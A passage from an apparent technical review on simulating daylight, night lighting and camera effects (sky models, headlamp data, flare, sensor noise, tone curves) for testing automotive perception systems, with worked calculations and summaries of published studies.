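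The user sets the density of air molecules, aerosols (fine droplets and dust) and ozone, with a value of 1 for typical city air. More aerosols give a paler sky and a weaker sun. Two older sky models, one by Preetham and one by Hosek and Wilkie, are still available, but Blender plans to remove them. A tester who has used one of them may need to keep a version of Blender that includes it to repeat the test with the same light.

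None of these models contains clouds. For an overcast day, lighting engineers use a standard sky that is three times as bright overhead as at the horizon. To give 10,000 lux on the road, its luminance has to be about 4,100 candelas per square metre overhead and 1,400 at the horizon. A uniformly grey sky can supply the same 10,000 lux to the road, but it puts more light on upright surfaces such as a pedestrian's coat. The uniform sky gives the coat half as much light as the road, the standard sky only about 40 percent. (Both figures leave out light reflected from the ground.)

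The sun can be part of the sky image or a separate light. mororo250 (2020), in *Google Summer of Code 2020 appleseed*, tried the first option in another open-source renderer, and the sun disc in the sky image caused fireflies (stray bright pixels). A separate sun light avoids them because the renderer aims shadow rays at it. The user then has to switch off the disc in the sky, or the sun will light the scene twice.

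### Captured environment maps and the missing sun

An environment map records a real sky with its clouds, along with the surrounding house fronts and trees. To make one, a photographer takes the same panorama at many exposures and merges them into a single image that stores radiance. The sun's luminance is about 1.6 billion candelas per square metre, whereas the average for a sunny scene is around 5,000. Even the shortest exposure often leaves the sun overexposed, so its value in the merged map is clipped to the highest the camera could record.

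The sun covers only 0.000068 steradians, so its illuminance is

1,600,000,000 · 0.000068 ≈ 109,000 lux.

If the map clips at 100,000 candelas per square metre, the sun's disc supplies only 6.8 lux. The sky still looks right, with a white spot where the sun should be, but a surface facing the sun receives about 20,000 lux instead of 129,000. Cars and pedestrians no longer cast sharp shadows, and chrome and wet asphalt lose their glare. The artist will probably raise the exposure until the picture looks bright enough, but the scene will still have the light of an overcast day under a blue sky.

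The file format can clip the sun too. Many maps use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which can't exceed 65,504. If a value of 1 stands for 1,000 candelas per square metre, the brightest possible sun gives about 4,500 lux, or 4 percent of what the real sun gives. A simple check is to light a pole in an empty scene with the map. If the map shows a clear sun but the pole casts no sharp shadow, the sun is clipped. Blender's Sun Position add-on can then lock a sun light to the bright spot in the map and turn the two together. The user still has to set the light's strength correctly, ideally from a light meter reading taken when the panorama was shot.

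A renderer also treats an environment map as infinitely far away. A rendered car that drives under a bridge shown in the map stays in full sunlight, because the bridge is only a picture. Anything that should cast a moving shadow on the traffic has to be in the scene as geometry.

### Headlamp beams and their data files

A headlamp's brightness depends strongly on direction, so engineers describe it with an intensity distribution, a table of candelas for each horizontal and vertical angle. Manufacturers usually measure the distribution and store it in a text file. The most common format for lamps in general is the IES file, named after the Illuminating Engineering Society. A renderer looks up the intensity in the direction of a surface, divides it by the square of the distance and allows for the tilt of the surface. BeamNG converts IES files into greyscale images that mask a spotlight, so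 that mid-grey lets half the light through. In Blender, the file controls the strength of the lamp through a texture. The file contains no colour, so the user has to add it.

Neale and Hessel (2009), in *Simulating Headlamp Illumination Using Photometric Light Clusters*, simulated a headlamp beam without a data file. They photographed the light from a truck's high beam, a sealed 65-watt halogen lamp, on a wall from 6, 9, 12 and 15 feet. They repeated this with parts of the lens covered, because different parts formed the bright centre and the wide edges. They then simulated the lamp with three computer lights, each shining through its own greyscale map.

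One step explains why a light at the position of the lens may not work. In their example, the wall had a luminance of 220 candelas per square metre at 1.8 metres and 50 at 4.5 metres. A point of light at the lens would give only

220 · (1.8/4.5)² ≈ 35

at the larger distance. The reflector and lens make the rays spread as if they came from farther back, and by the same formula a point 0.66 metres behind the lens fits both values. If this held all the way to a pedestrian 50 metres away, a light placed at the lens and adjusted at 1.8 metres would be 45 percent too weak there. Laboratories avoid most of this problem by measuring headlamps from much farther away, typically 25 metres.

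Neale and Hessel compared the luminance of the simulated and real lamps at 20 points on the wall. The simulation was within 5 percent of the real lamp at 15 points and within 15 percent at all 20. Part of the difference may come from the luminance meter, whose readings fluctuated by 10 to 15 percent in the brightest areas. The match is good, but it has been shown only up to 15 feet (4.6 metres). The researchers expect it to hold farther away because the beam changes less there. They also say the method needs testing under real conditions and with newer lamps, which often have a clear cover and no separate lens.

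*Optimizing Night Driving Simulations* (Liang, 2025), a thesis written with Volvo Cars, cites another study by Neale and others that found significant differences between light calculated from standard photometric files and measurements of real headlamps. Such a file therefore does not guarantee a correct beam. The tester can check the simulated beam against measurements of the actual car's light on a wall and at a few points on a dark road.

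### The low-beam cut-off

The low beam has a sharp upper edge, the cut-off, which keeps the light out of oncoming drivers' eyes. In Europe, garages typically aim this edge about 1 percent below the horizontal, so it drops 10 centimetres every 10 metres. The edge rises on the kerb side so the beam reaches signs and people at the roadside.

For a headlamp 0.65 metres above the road, the flat part of the beam's upper edge is 15 centimetres high at 50 metres and reaches the ground at 65. If the lamp emits 20,000 candelas just below the edge and 400 above it, a pedestrian who enters the road from the oncoming side, 50 metres ahead, receives 8 lux on the shoes and 0.16 on the coat. An ordinary spotlight has a round cone that lights the whole person, which makes this pedestrian much too easy to find.

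If the car tilts up or down by half a degree, for example while braking or accelerating, the upper edge of the headlamp beam moves by 44 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. A data file with one value per degree blurs that edge over almost 90 centimetres at the same distance, which is about half a person's height. Liang rendered the same beam at several angular resolutions in AVxcelerate, a commercial headlamp simulator, and found the largest differences where the intensity changed abruptly, especially at the upper edge. Volvo staff also told Liang that current tools of this kind handle asphalt and retroreflective signs poorly, so the rendered image can be wrong even when the beam is correct.

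### Street lamps, windows and the night sky

Street lamps hang high and light the road at an angle. A lamp of I candelas at height h gives the road

E = I · cos³θ / h²,

where θ is the angle between the vertical and the ray from the lamp. One cosine comes from the slanting light and the other two from the greater distance. With 1,000 candelas in every direction and a height of 8 metres, the road receives 15.6 lux directly below the lamp. Halfway between two such lamps, 15 metres from each, the pair provides only 3.3. Real street lamps send more light sideways to even out these pools, which is why they also need a data file. BeamNG gives 3 to 5 lux as typical for a small street at night and 10 to 20 for a city street.

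Under the same lamps, the light on a pedestrian's coat depends on where the pedestrian stands. Halfway between two lamps, a coat facing one of them receives 3.1 lux, almost as much as the road. Directly below a lamp, the light falls on the head and shoulders, and little reaches the front of the coat. A test with street lamps should therefore place pedestrians at several points between the poles.

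Artists often add lit windows as decoration and give them an arbitrary brightness, but a realistic value is easy to estimate. In a room lit to 300 lux, light walls that reflect 70 percent have a luminance of about 67 candelas per square metre. A window of 1.5 square metres then acts like a lamp of 100 candelas and puts 4 lux on someone standing 5 metres in front of it, as much as the lamps of a small street. If the room is lit to 50 lux, as a living room might be, the window gives less than 1 lux. In Blender, the window of the 300-lux room needs an emission strength of only 0.1. At a strength of 1, it would be ten times too bright and could outshine the street lamps.

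Sky glow is artificial light that the air and clouds scatter back down. A natural night sky has a luminance of about 0.0002 candelas per square metre, and a clear sky over a city might have 0.007. The city sky adds only about 0.02 lux to the road, which hardly matters under street lamps, though low cloud can make the glow several times stronger. On an unlit road outside town, the glow can make a tree line or a person on a crest visible as a silhouette, which is lost if the scene is rendered with a completely black sky.

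### When the lamp itself is in view

A simple spotlight emits light from a single point, so it has no surface for a camera to see. This works for the car's own headlamps, which are outside its camera's view, but an oncoming car's headlamps would light the road and still look switched off. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) avoid spotlights in *ISETHDR* for this reason. A bright headlamp is often the hardest part of a night image, because its light spreads in the lens and can hide a cyclist beside it.

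Game developers usually add a glowing lens to the invisible spotlight. BeamNG recommends a luminance of 10,000 to 20,000 candelas per square metre for the lens of a modern LED low beam, and describes its values as practical starting points, not measurements. The value suits a camera above the cut-off. A lamp with a face of 0.02 square metres that emits 400 candelas in that direction has a luminance of 20,000. Within the beam, at 20,000 candelas, the same face has a luminance of

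20,000 / 0.02 = 1,000,000 candelas per square metre.

When an oncoming car drives over a bump, its beam sweeps across the camera and the lamps seem to flash. A simulated lens with a fixed glow doesn't reproduce this flash, so the rendered images leave out the most difficult moment.

An area light is a surface that the camera can see and that also lights the road. The area lights in PBRT, the renderer that Liu and colleagues use, spread their light over a whole hemisphere, which is far too wide for a headlamp. A matte surface that reached 20,000 candelas straight ahead would emit 63,000 lumens in total, while a light confined to a 20-degree cone would reach the same intensity with about 1,900 lumens. Liu and colleagues therefore added a control for the beam angle, and they use these lights for headlamps, tail lamps, indicators, brake lamps and street lamps. Setting only the beam angle gives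 a round beam, so a low beam also needs the intensity table.

Blender's area lights have a similar control, called Spread. According to the code change *Cycles: add a spread setting for area lights*, it works like a honeycomb grid in front of a photographer's lamp, weakening the rays that leave at an angle while keeping the total power the same. Lights are not directly visible in the image, however, according to Blender's *Light Settings (Cycles)*. To make an oncoming car's headlamps visible, the user can give each lens an emitting material whose strength depends on direction. The lens then looks bright from inside the beam and dimmer from outside, and it lights the road in the same pattern.

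### The same road at noon and at night

Take a pedestrian in a dark coat with a reflectance of 0.05, standing 50 metres ahead in the main part of a 20,000-candela beam. The coat receives 20,000/50² = 8 lux. If it faces the lamp, its luminance is

0.05 · 8 / π ≈ 0.13 candelas per square metre.

Asphalt with a reflectance of 0.1 in 100,000 lux of sunlight has a luminance of

0.1 · 100,000 / π ≈ 3,200 candelas per square metre,

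about 25,000 times as much.

| Luminance in candelas per square metre | Noon | Night, headlamps only |
|---|---|---|
| Dark coat facing the light | 1,600 | 0.13 |
| Asphalt at the pedestrian's feet | 3,200 | 0.003 to 0.05 |
| Oncoming headlamp, seen from inside its beam | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The lower night figure for the asphalt is for a perfectly matte road, and the higher one includes the backward scattering of rough asphalt.

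At noon, the coat is half as bright as the road, but in the headlamps at night it is at least two and a half times as bright as the road. Darkening a daytime image would therefore give the wrong night scene, because the pedestrian would still be darker than the road. The headlamp is 600 times as bright as the coat at noon and almost 8 million times as bright at night. No ordinary image file can store that range, and at 0.13 candelas per square metre the camera also receives so little light that noise becomes a serious problem.

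### Light groups

Liu and colleagues found an economical way to cover this range of conditions. Their dataset, ISETHDR, has 2,000 scenes of country roads with cars, buses, trucks, cyclists, pedestrians and deer. They rendered each scene four times, once with only the sky as a light source, once with only the headlamps, once with only the street lamps, and once with the remaining lights, such as tail lamps and bicycle lights. Each of the four images, which together form a light group, stores radiance at many wavelengths. The finished scene is a weighted sum:

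L_total(x, y, λ) = Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(x, y, λ).

Lᵢ is the radiance from light source i at pixel (x, y) and wavelength λ, and wᵢ is the weight chosen to set that source's strength. For a day scene, the sky's weight gives it a luminance of about 3,000 candelas per square metre. For a night scene, the sky's weight is several orders of magnitude lower, and the lamps provide most of the light.

The addition is physically correct because the lamps and the sky are incoherent sources, whose light waves have no fixed timing relative to one another. If two waves with amplitudes a and b meet, their combined power is

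a² + b² + 2ab · cos Δ,

where Δ is the shift between them. With light from two lasers in step, the last term can double the total power of equal waves or cancel it. With light from a headlamp and the sky, Δ changes at random and extremely fast, so the last term averages to zero and only the separate powers remain. Reflection does not disturb this, since ordinary surfaces return a fixed fraction of the light whatever else is shining on them. Doubling a lamp doubles its direct light and all its reflections.

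The sum is accurate only for unprocessed radiance. Screen images store brightness nonlinearly, so two lights that each produce a pixel value of 128 together produce about 176, not 256. Clamping also makes the sum inaccurate, because it removes more from bright samples than from weak ones. Cycles can output light groups too, and a tester who uses them should switch clamping off.

Twenty lighting conditions for 2,000 scenes would normally require 40,000 renderings. With light groups, 8,000 are enough, and every leaf and car stays in exactly the same place, so the images are well suited to changing one condition at a time. In principle, weights that vary with wavelength could also turn sodium lamps into LEDs, provided that all lamps in the group have the same spectrum. But each weight applies to a whole group, so switching off one broken street lamp requires a separate rendering for that lamp.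 Moving the sun or changing from high to low beam also requires new renderings.

The evidence that the night scenes are realistic comes mostly from comparing images by eye. Measuring radiance point by point on a real road with moving traffic is impractical, so Liu and colleagues compared simulated images with photographs from a Google Pixel 4a phone at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. The brightness range and the glare around the headlamps were similar. However, the photographs and the simulation show different scenes, so a twofold error in the brightness of the street lamps could easily go unnoticed.

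Such an error can matter a great deal, as the dark coat shows. Suppose the pedestrian is halfway between the two street lamps from the earlier example. The street lamps alone give the coat a luminance of 0.05 and the asphalt, with the usual R3 road table, about 0.23. The headlamps alone give the coat 0.13 and the asphalt about 0.05. With both at full strength, the coat is darker than the road, at 0.18 against 0.28. If the weight of the street lamps falls to 0.43, as it might when a town dims its lights after midnight, both surfaces have a luminance of about 0.15 and the coat blends into the road. At lower weights, the coat is brighter than the road. A tester can vary the weight in small steps without rendering again, and find the range in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

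## Turning rendered light into a camera image

A perception system receives pixel values from a particular camera, so a rendered night scene with the right radiance everywhere becomes a test image only after that camera's effects are added. The lens, sensor and processing can hide a pedestrian whom the renderer lit correctly.

By default, renderers skip most of these stages. Blender's standard camera works like a pinhole, with all light passing through one point, so straight kerbs stay straight and everything is in focus. Blender then applies a tone curve that makes the picture look good on a screen. It doesn't simulate a sensor between these steps, so the only noise in the image is left over from rendering, even on a dark coat at night. Many real-time simulators also use ideal pinhole cameras and leave out lens flare, coloured fringes and the skew that comes from reading a sensor row by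 row, according to the review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025).

A camera model replaces these defaults with calculations that follow the order of steps in a real camera. Flare arises in the lens, so the model has to add it before the sensor noise, and it has to add the noise before applying the tone curve.

### Distortion, vignetting and blur

A wide-angle lens bends straight lines. The usual correction moves a point at distance r from the image centre, measured in focal lengths, to

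r′ = r · (1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴),

with k₁ and k₂ fitted to photographs of a checkerboard. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Synthetic image generation for robot simulation*, matched a robot's wide-angle camera to within 1 percent this way.

When lens distortion is applied to a rendered image, the labels have to be shifted along with the pixels. With the 1,590-pixel focal length of Synscapes and a distortion coefficient k₁ of −0.3, a point 636 pixels from the image centre shifts inwards by 31 pixels. A pedestrian 50 metres away is only about 16 pixels wide, so a box calculated with the pinhole formula, which ignores distortion, could miss the person completely.

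Vignetting darkens the edges of the picture. Brightness falls as cos⁴θ, where θ is the angle between the incoming light and the lens axis. The aperture and the pixel each look narrower from the side, which gives two of the cosines, and the longer path gives the other two. At 30 degrees, 56 percent of the light remains. Real lenses depart from this rule, so *DiffPhysCam* (Chen, Batagoda and Negrut, 2025) scales the loss by a factor measured on the real camera.

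Every lens spreads the light from a point over a small patch, whose shape is the point spread function. The program reproduces this blur by convolution, which replaces every point of the scene with this patch, weighted by the point's radiance, and adds up the patches.

Part of the patch comes from imperfect focus. For a lens focused far away, the formula that Chen and colleagues use gives a blur diameter, in pixels, of about

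D = f² / (N · C · d),

where f is the focal length, C the pixel size and d the distance of the object. N is the f-number, the focal length divided by the width of the aperture. With pixels of 3 micrometres, a focal length of 1,590 pixels is 4.8 millimetres. At f/4, a car 2 metres away then blurs over one pixel and a pedestrian at 50 metres over 0.04, so a tester can usually ignore focus. Diffraction, the spreading of light waves at the aperture, is more important. It turns a point of green light into a disc about 5.4 micrometres wide, almost two pixels, at every distance. *DiffPhysCam* leaves diffraction out.

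### Flare

Some of the light from a bright lamp strays much farther than a few pixels. The edges of the aperture scatter it into streaks, and dust and scratches spread it into a haze. In ISETHDR, the dataset built from light groups, Liu and colleagues compute this flare from the pupil function, which describes what happens to a light wave at each point (x, y) of the aperture:

w(x, y, λ) = a(x, y, λ) · exp(i · φ(x, y, λ)).

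The factor a is the share of the wave's amplitude that gets through. It is 1 where the glass is clear and 0 outside the aperture or behind an opaque speck of dust. The phase φ records how far the lens advances or delays the wave compared with a perfect lens. The point spread function is then

P(x, y, λ) = |F(w(x, y, λ))|²,

where F is the Fourier transform, which adds up the waves from all parts of the aperture for each point on the sensor. An aperture with four straight blades produces a cross of streaks, and a circular one has no preferred direction. The program convolves P with the scene's radiance separately for each wavelength, and only then applies distortion and vignetting.

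A common shortcut is to paste a picture of flare onto the lamps in a finished image. Liu and colleagues object that an ordinary image no longer contains the strength of the lamp. Take the oncoming headlamp from the night example, with a luminance of 1,000,000 candelas per square metre. At 50 metres it covers about 20 pixels. Suppose the lens scatters 1 percent of its light evenly over the surrounding 100,000 pixels. Each of them receives

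20 · 1,000,000 · 0.01 / 100,000 = 2 candelas per square metre,

fifteen times the luminance of the dark coat. If the image file clips everything above 10, the same sum gives 0.00002. The artist therefore has to guess the strength of the flare, and the guess decides whether the pedestrian beside the lamp is visible.

Pasting a ready-made star onto a headlamp also gets the shape of the flare wrong. Each point on the lamp's surface produces its own streaks, so a wide lamp's flare differs from a small one's, but the pasted star has the same shape for both.

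The ISETHDR model covers only scattered light, so it omits the ghost images of the lamp that form when light reflects between glass surfaces inside the lens. A surface with a modern coating reflects less than 1 percent of the light, and a ghost needs two reflections, so it has less than a ten-thousandth of the lamp's light. That can still be too much at night. A ghost with a ten-thousandth of the lamp's light, spread over a thousand times the lamp's area, would have a luminance of 0.1, close to the coat's 0.13.

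### Four photons from a dark coat

The coat's luminance also determines how much the sensor has to work with. Assume a lossless f/4 lens, a pixel 3 micrometres wide and an exposure of 16 milliseconds, about the longest possible at 60 frames per second. Seen from the sensor, the aperture is a bright disc covering π/(4N²) steradians, so the illuminance on the sensor is

E = π · L / (4 · N²) = π · 0.13 / (4 · 16) ≈ 0.0064 lux.

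The pixel has an area of 9 × 10⁻¹² square metres and therefore receives 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ lumens. If all the light has a wavelength of 555 nanometres, 683 lumens make a watt, which gives 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. Over 16 milliseconds this adds up to 1.35 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. One photon of this colour carries 3.58 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the pixel receives

1.35 × 10⁻¹⁸ / 3.58 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 3.8 photons.

Photons arrive at random, so a count that averages n photons varies by about √n between exposures. The coat's signal of 3.8 is therefore only about twice its own noise of 1.9.

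| Surface | Luminance (cd/m²) | Photons | Signal divided by photon noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat in headlamps | 0.13 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Dark coat at noon | 1,600 | 46,000 | 215 |
| Asphalt at noon | 3,200 | 92,000 | 304 |
| Oncoming headlamp | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 5,400 |

A pixel of this size might hold 10,000 electrons, one for each photon it detects, so a real camera would use a much shorter exposure at noon. At night the scene is too dim for that. The formula above gives 29 photons per pixel for a luminance of 1 candela per square metre, and Liu and colleagues likewise estimate a few dozen for luminances of 1 to 10. An f/2 lens would collect four times as much light.

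Darkening a daytime rendering does not reproduce the noise of a real night image, because the dark version stays as smooth as an image made from thousands of photons. Brightening a real night image does not improve its signal-to-noise ratio, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor, as *RawVLA* (2026) points out in a study of camera processing for robots.

### Exposure time and motion

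A longer exposure collects more photons from the coat but also more flare. Liu and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated phone images shows this with a cyclist and a motorcyclist riding in front of headlamps, at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. The riders at first become easier to see as the exposure increases, but at 40 milliseconds the glare from the headlamps hides a large part of both.

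Lengthening the exposure from 5 to 40 milliseconds collects eight times the light, which improves the ratio of signal to photon noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. It also enlarges the white patch around the lamp, where flare saturates the sensor. If the flare weakens with the square of the distance from the lamp, the patch's radius also grows by a factor of 2.8. With pasted flare of a fixed size, the cyclist would keep getting clearer as the exposure lengthened, so a test on such images would favour an exposure that is too long.

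Flare degrades the image even where no pixels saturate. In the earlier example, it adds 2 candelas per square metre, or 58 photons per pixel, to both the coat and the road behind it. The difference between them stays at 2.3 photons, but the noise rises from about 2 to 8 photons.

The camera and the objects around it also move during the exposure. A car driving at 50 kilometres per hour covers 22 centimetres in 16 milliseconds. In its camera's image, a sign 3 metres to the side smears over 11 pixels when it is 10 metres ahead but over less than half a pixel at 50 metres, so blurring the whole image evenly is wrong. *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes a Stanford simulator that moves each object during rendering, so every car blurs according to its own speed and direction. Jungerman and colleagues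 instead render sharp frames, use a neural network to fill in the moments between them, and build the blurred image from the result. This is faster, but rendering too few frames produces severe artefacts. The frames have to be averaged in linear light, before clipping, because a headlamp leaves a much brighter streak than its clipped pixel value would.

Many sensors start and finish exposing each row slightly later than the one above. If the last row is exposed 16 milliseconds after the first, a vertical pole beside the road can lean by 11 pixels in an image taken from a moving car. A renderer that renders every row at the same instant shows the pole upright.

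### Colour filters and noise

A pixel counts photons without registering their colour. Most cameras therefore put a colour filter over each pixel, usually in the Bayer pattern, which has two green pixels for each red pixel and each blue pixel. To compute a pixel's value, the model multiplies the incoming light at each wavelength by the filter's transmission and the sensor's sensitivity, and adds up the results.

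Each filter rejects about two-thirds of the photons. White LED light, on the other hand, has about twice as many photons per lumen as the 555-nanometre light in the calculation, because the eye is less sensitive to most of its colours. If the sensor detects 70 percent of what passes the filter, the coat yields

3.8 · 2 · (1/3) · 0.7 ≈ 1.8 electrons.

The electronics add read noise, an error of perhaps 2 electrons each time the sensor reads a pixel. Heat adds a dark current, which grows with the exposure time t. For a signal of S electrons, the total noise is

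√(S + D · t + σ²),

where D is the dark current in electrons per second and σ the read noise. Without dark current, this comes to 2.4 electrons for the coat, more than its signal.

A detector that pools many pixels can still find the pedestrian's outline. If the coat covers 450 pixels, the noise of their average is only 2.4/√450, or 0.11 electrons, while the coat's signal exceeds the road's by 1.1 electrons. A hand or a bag a few pixels wide disappears in the noise. Without a noise model, the outline and these small details would all be visible in the test image.

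Many models, including *DiffPhysCam*, draw photon noise from a bell curve instead of the exact Poisson distribution. Chen and colleagues note that this works if there are enough photons. It fails at a mean of 1.8 electrons per pixel, where the bell curve gives 9 percent of pixels a negative number of electrons. A night test should therefore use the Poisson distribution.

### Capturing a high dynamic range

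With these losses, the pixel in the example saturates at about 740 candelas per square metre. Some car cameras extend this range by taking several exposures in quick succession, so moving objects appear in slightly different places in each one. Others collect the different signals in a single exposure.

Liu and colleagues simulated an Omnivision sensor of this second type, in which every pixel contains a large and a small light detector. The small one is 100 times less sensitive, so in the example it would saturate at 74,000. The camera reads the large detector at two amplifications and switches to the small one wherever the large one is saturated. This kept both the dark walls and the bright exit visible in a simulated tunnel, and it made the motorcyclist near the headlamps visible again.

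Across all 2,000 scenes, the gain nearly disappeared. Average precision stayed at 0.39 for cars and rose from 0.224 to 0.244 for people. A second design, which replaces one of the two green filters with clear glass to catch more light, raised the score for cars at night from 0.32 to 0.35. Liu and colleagues warn that such averages can hide improvements in important cases. A test set made up mostly of easy scenes could also hide the effect of a poor camera model on the few scenes with a cyclist in front of headlamps.

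### From sensor values to a finished picture

The raw image has only one colour per pixel. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, which softens edges and can give them false colours. It also spreads each pixel's noise into its neighbours, so noise added independently to each pixel of a finished picture has the wrong texture.

White balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors so that a grey surface looks grey under the current light. A renderer effectively starts with perfect white balance, but a real camera has to estimate the factors and often gets them wrong, for instance on a street with both sodium and LED lamps.

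The tone curve then compresses the values to fit the range of the image file, often by raising them to a power below 1. In the night example, the coat is 2.6 times as bright as the road. With an exponent of 1/2.2, the coat's pixel value is only 1.5 times the road's, and with an exponent of 0.1, it is only 1.1 times the road's. Carmakers' cameras don't necessarily use the same tone curves as consumer cameras, and manufacturers often keep their curves secret.

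Compression usually comes last. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores faint, fine detail less accurately, including the detail that distinguishes a distant dark coat from the road. If a tester saves rendered images as lossless PNG files but the car's recorder compresses its video, the test result may be too favourable.

### Removing one component at a time

Modelling all of these stages takes work, and some may not affect a given perception system. To test them separately, Elmquist and colleagues drove a one-sixth-scale car through a laboratory with red and green cones and measured the positions of the camera and cones. They then rebuilt the room in Blender and rendered the same views. Their baseline simulation included 20 ceiling lights, floor reflections, a calibrated lens and the real camera's strong colour cast. They changed one of these at a time, or added noise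 or demosaicing, and measured how differently a cone detector performed on similar parts of the real and simulated images.

For a detector trained on real photographs, the only change that mattered much was replacing the calibrated lens model with a pinhole model. This made the simulation far less realistic, probably because it stretched the cones near the edges of the image. A simpler formula for lens distortion did about as well as the calibrated one. Noise, demosaicing and the number of rays per pixel had little effect on the detectors.

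Colour mattered more when Elmquist and colleagues trained detectors on the simulated images. When the simulation used perfect white balance instead of the real camera's colour cast, a detector's score in simulation became a poor predictor of its score on real images.

They repeated the study with a segmentation network, comparing images from Grand Theft Auto V with real ones from Cityscapes. Matching the game's average colours to those of Cityscapes made the network trained on real images behave a little more like it did on real streets. Also matching brightness and contrast brought no further gain. In both settings, using a neural network to make the whole rendered image look like a real photograph changed the results more than any camera component did.

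The preprint of this study, *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022), concludes that large changes in colour and scene far outweigh local artefacts, and that such changes can come from white balance and automatic exposure. The evidence is better for white balance than for exposure, because the researchers simulated exposure changes only by shifting and stretching the brightness of finished images. These adjustments cannot recover detail lost in a saturated lamp or add the noise of a short exposure.

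Elmquist and colleagues' finding about noise applies to good light. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 percent of the brightness range, and their real images had even less. In the pixels showing the dark coat, the noise is larger than the signal. They advise rechecking the result for other tasks and algorithms, and a night test clearly needs such a check.

### Training on one camera and testing on another

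A network that has learned from one camera can fail on the images of another, even if both are real. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, measured this by training car detectors on 3,000 images from one dataset and testing them on others. Their simulated images came from PBRT and a detailed sensor model. These are some of the average precisions:

| Trained on | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD | Tested on KITTI | Tested on simulated images |
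|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| BDD | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The detector trained on BDD, the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset, coped better with unfamiliar cameras, possibly because BDD contains images from many different cameras. The detector trained on Cityscapes lost less performance on the simulated images than on BDD's real ones. This is encouraging but not enough for testers, who want to reproduce the particular camera in the car. The datasets also differ in their streets and labelling rules, so the table does not isolate the effect of the camera.

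To isolate the camera's effect, the team kept the simulated scenes the same and changed the camera. The choice of colour filters made almost no difference to car detection. Detectors trained on images from monochrome, Bayer or mostly clear sensors all scored about 0.79 on each other's 10-bit images. The result might differ for traffic lights, whose meaning depends on colour.

Detectors did about equally well across a range of tone-curve exponents when the training and test images used the same one, but they did poorly when the two exponents differed by more than 0.1. A tester who leaves Blender's tone curve for screens in place could therefore find failures unrelated to the scene.

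Bit depth, the number of binary digits per pixel value, had a similar effect. On monochrome images, detectors trained and tested at the same bit depth scored 0.79 at both 8 and 10 bits. A detector trained at 10 bits fell to 0.72 on 8-bit images, and one trained at 8 bits fell to 0.62 on 10-bit images. On raw colour images, detectors scored only 0.38 even when trained and tested at 8 bits, but demosaicing raised the score to 0.80. At 10 bits, demosaicing did not significantly improve the score.

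Exposure control affected image quality. When the exposure was based on the brightest part of the whole image, a bright sky left cars in the shade too dark, and detectors scored about 0.7 regardless of which images they had trained on. Basing the exposure on the central area in front of the car raised the score to 0.79. A camera model therefore needs to reproduce the real camera's exposure rule as well as its sensor.

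### Light level against sharpness

*Using Simulation to Quantify the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2023), by the Stanford group and Ford, compared 13 simulated cameras using 300 rendered country roads, each with one car 25 to 200 metres away. The detector was trained on ordinary photographs. In daylight, raising the resolution from 75 to 125 line pairs per millimetre, a large step in photography, added about 20 metres to the range at which the detector reached a precision of 0.5. Going from day to night changed the results far more, and sharper optics helped less in the dark.

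At 150 metres, more light sometimes made detection worse because the simulated exposure control had saturated some of the images. A tester without access to the raw sensor values could easily have blamed the perception system.

### Fitting the artefacts to a real camera

If a camera's maker does not publish its details, a tester can estimate them from its pictures. Hagn and Grau (2022) did this for the Cityscapes dataset in *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation*. They measured noise on evenly coloured surfaces in about ten images, and colour fringes on traffic signs near the edges of ten other images. They then added these effects to street scenes rendered in Cycles, along with blur, automatic exposure and a tone curve.

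To refine the settings, they trained a segmentation network on the altered images, tested it on Cityscapes and compared its per-image scores with those of a network trained on Cityscapes itself. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which here is the average gap between scores of the same rank after both lists are sorted. If one network scores 30, 40 and 50 percent on three images and the other scores 50, 60 and 70, the distance is 20 percentage points. A program adjusted the settings until this distance stopped shrinking.

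The distance fell from 32.7 to about 27, and the mean IoU on Cityscapes rose from 40.4 to 47.6 percent. Careful measurement had already put most of the settings close to their final values. Starting from random settings also helped, but it took 22 rounds instead of 6 and gave a lower final score.

Hagn and Grau also changed exposure and the tone curve, which alter the whole picture, so their experiment does not show which of the effects produced the gain of seven points. The gain may therefore be compatible with the finding by Elmquist and colleagues that noise and fine detail hardly mattered, although the two results seem to conflict. The experiment also measures how useful the images are for training, not testing. A network may learn better from blurred, noisy images simply because it can no longer rely on the unnaturally clean edges of rendered objects. Hagn and Grau's noise model would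 also need changing for night scenes, because it adds the same amount of noise to dark and bright pixels.

### What later work has added

*DiffPhysCam* makes calibration more systematic. Chen and colleagues fit a factor in each stage to measurements of a real camera, and the program can calculate how a small change in any setting would alter the image. *DiffPhysCam* leaves out motion blur and flare, so it suits a slow robot in good light better than a car facing headlamps. Jungerman and colleagues include motion blur, saturation and both kinds of noise, but their dataset contains only indoor scenes.

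Other researchers try to make the perception system less dependent on the camera. *RAWild* (2026) trains a detector on simulated raw images with many different exposures, colours of light and sensor sensitivities. Two numbers per colour channel describe most of the variation in sensitivity between real cameras, so a tester could also use them to simulate plausible cameras.

Even cameras of the same model differ. *SimWeaver* (2026), which presents a simulator for robots that handle soft objects, measured three Intel cameras with exposure, gain and white balance fixed by hand. The three gave white surfaces different tints, and the red value of one drifted by about 29 steps out of 255 within five seconds. Calibration beforehand could not remove the drift. Robots trained without random changes to brightness and colour failed every real task. One perfectly matched virtual camera is therefore not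 enough for a driving test. The tester should repeat the scene across the range of tints and brightness measured on several real cameras, and check whether the perception system detects the pedestrian in every version.

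## Comparing rendered and real images directly

The most direct way to check a simulated camera image is to photograph a real scene, render the same scene and compare the two. If they differ, the cause may be the simulation or a wrong guess about a lamp or a surface. To rule out wrong guesses, researchers have to measure everything in the scene, which limits them to very simple scenes.

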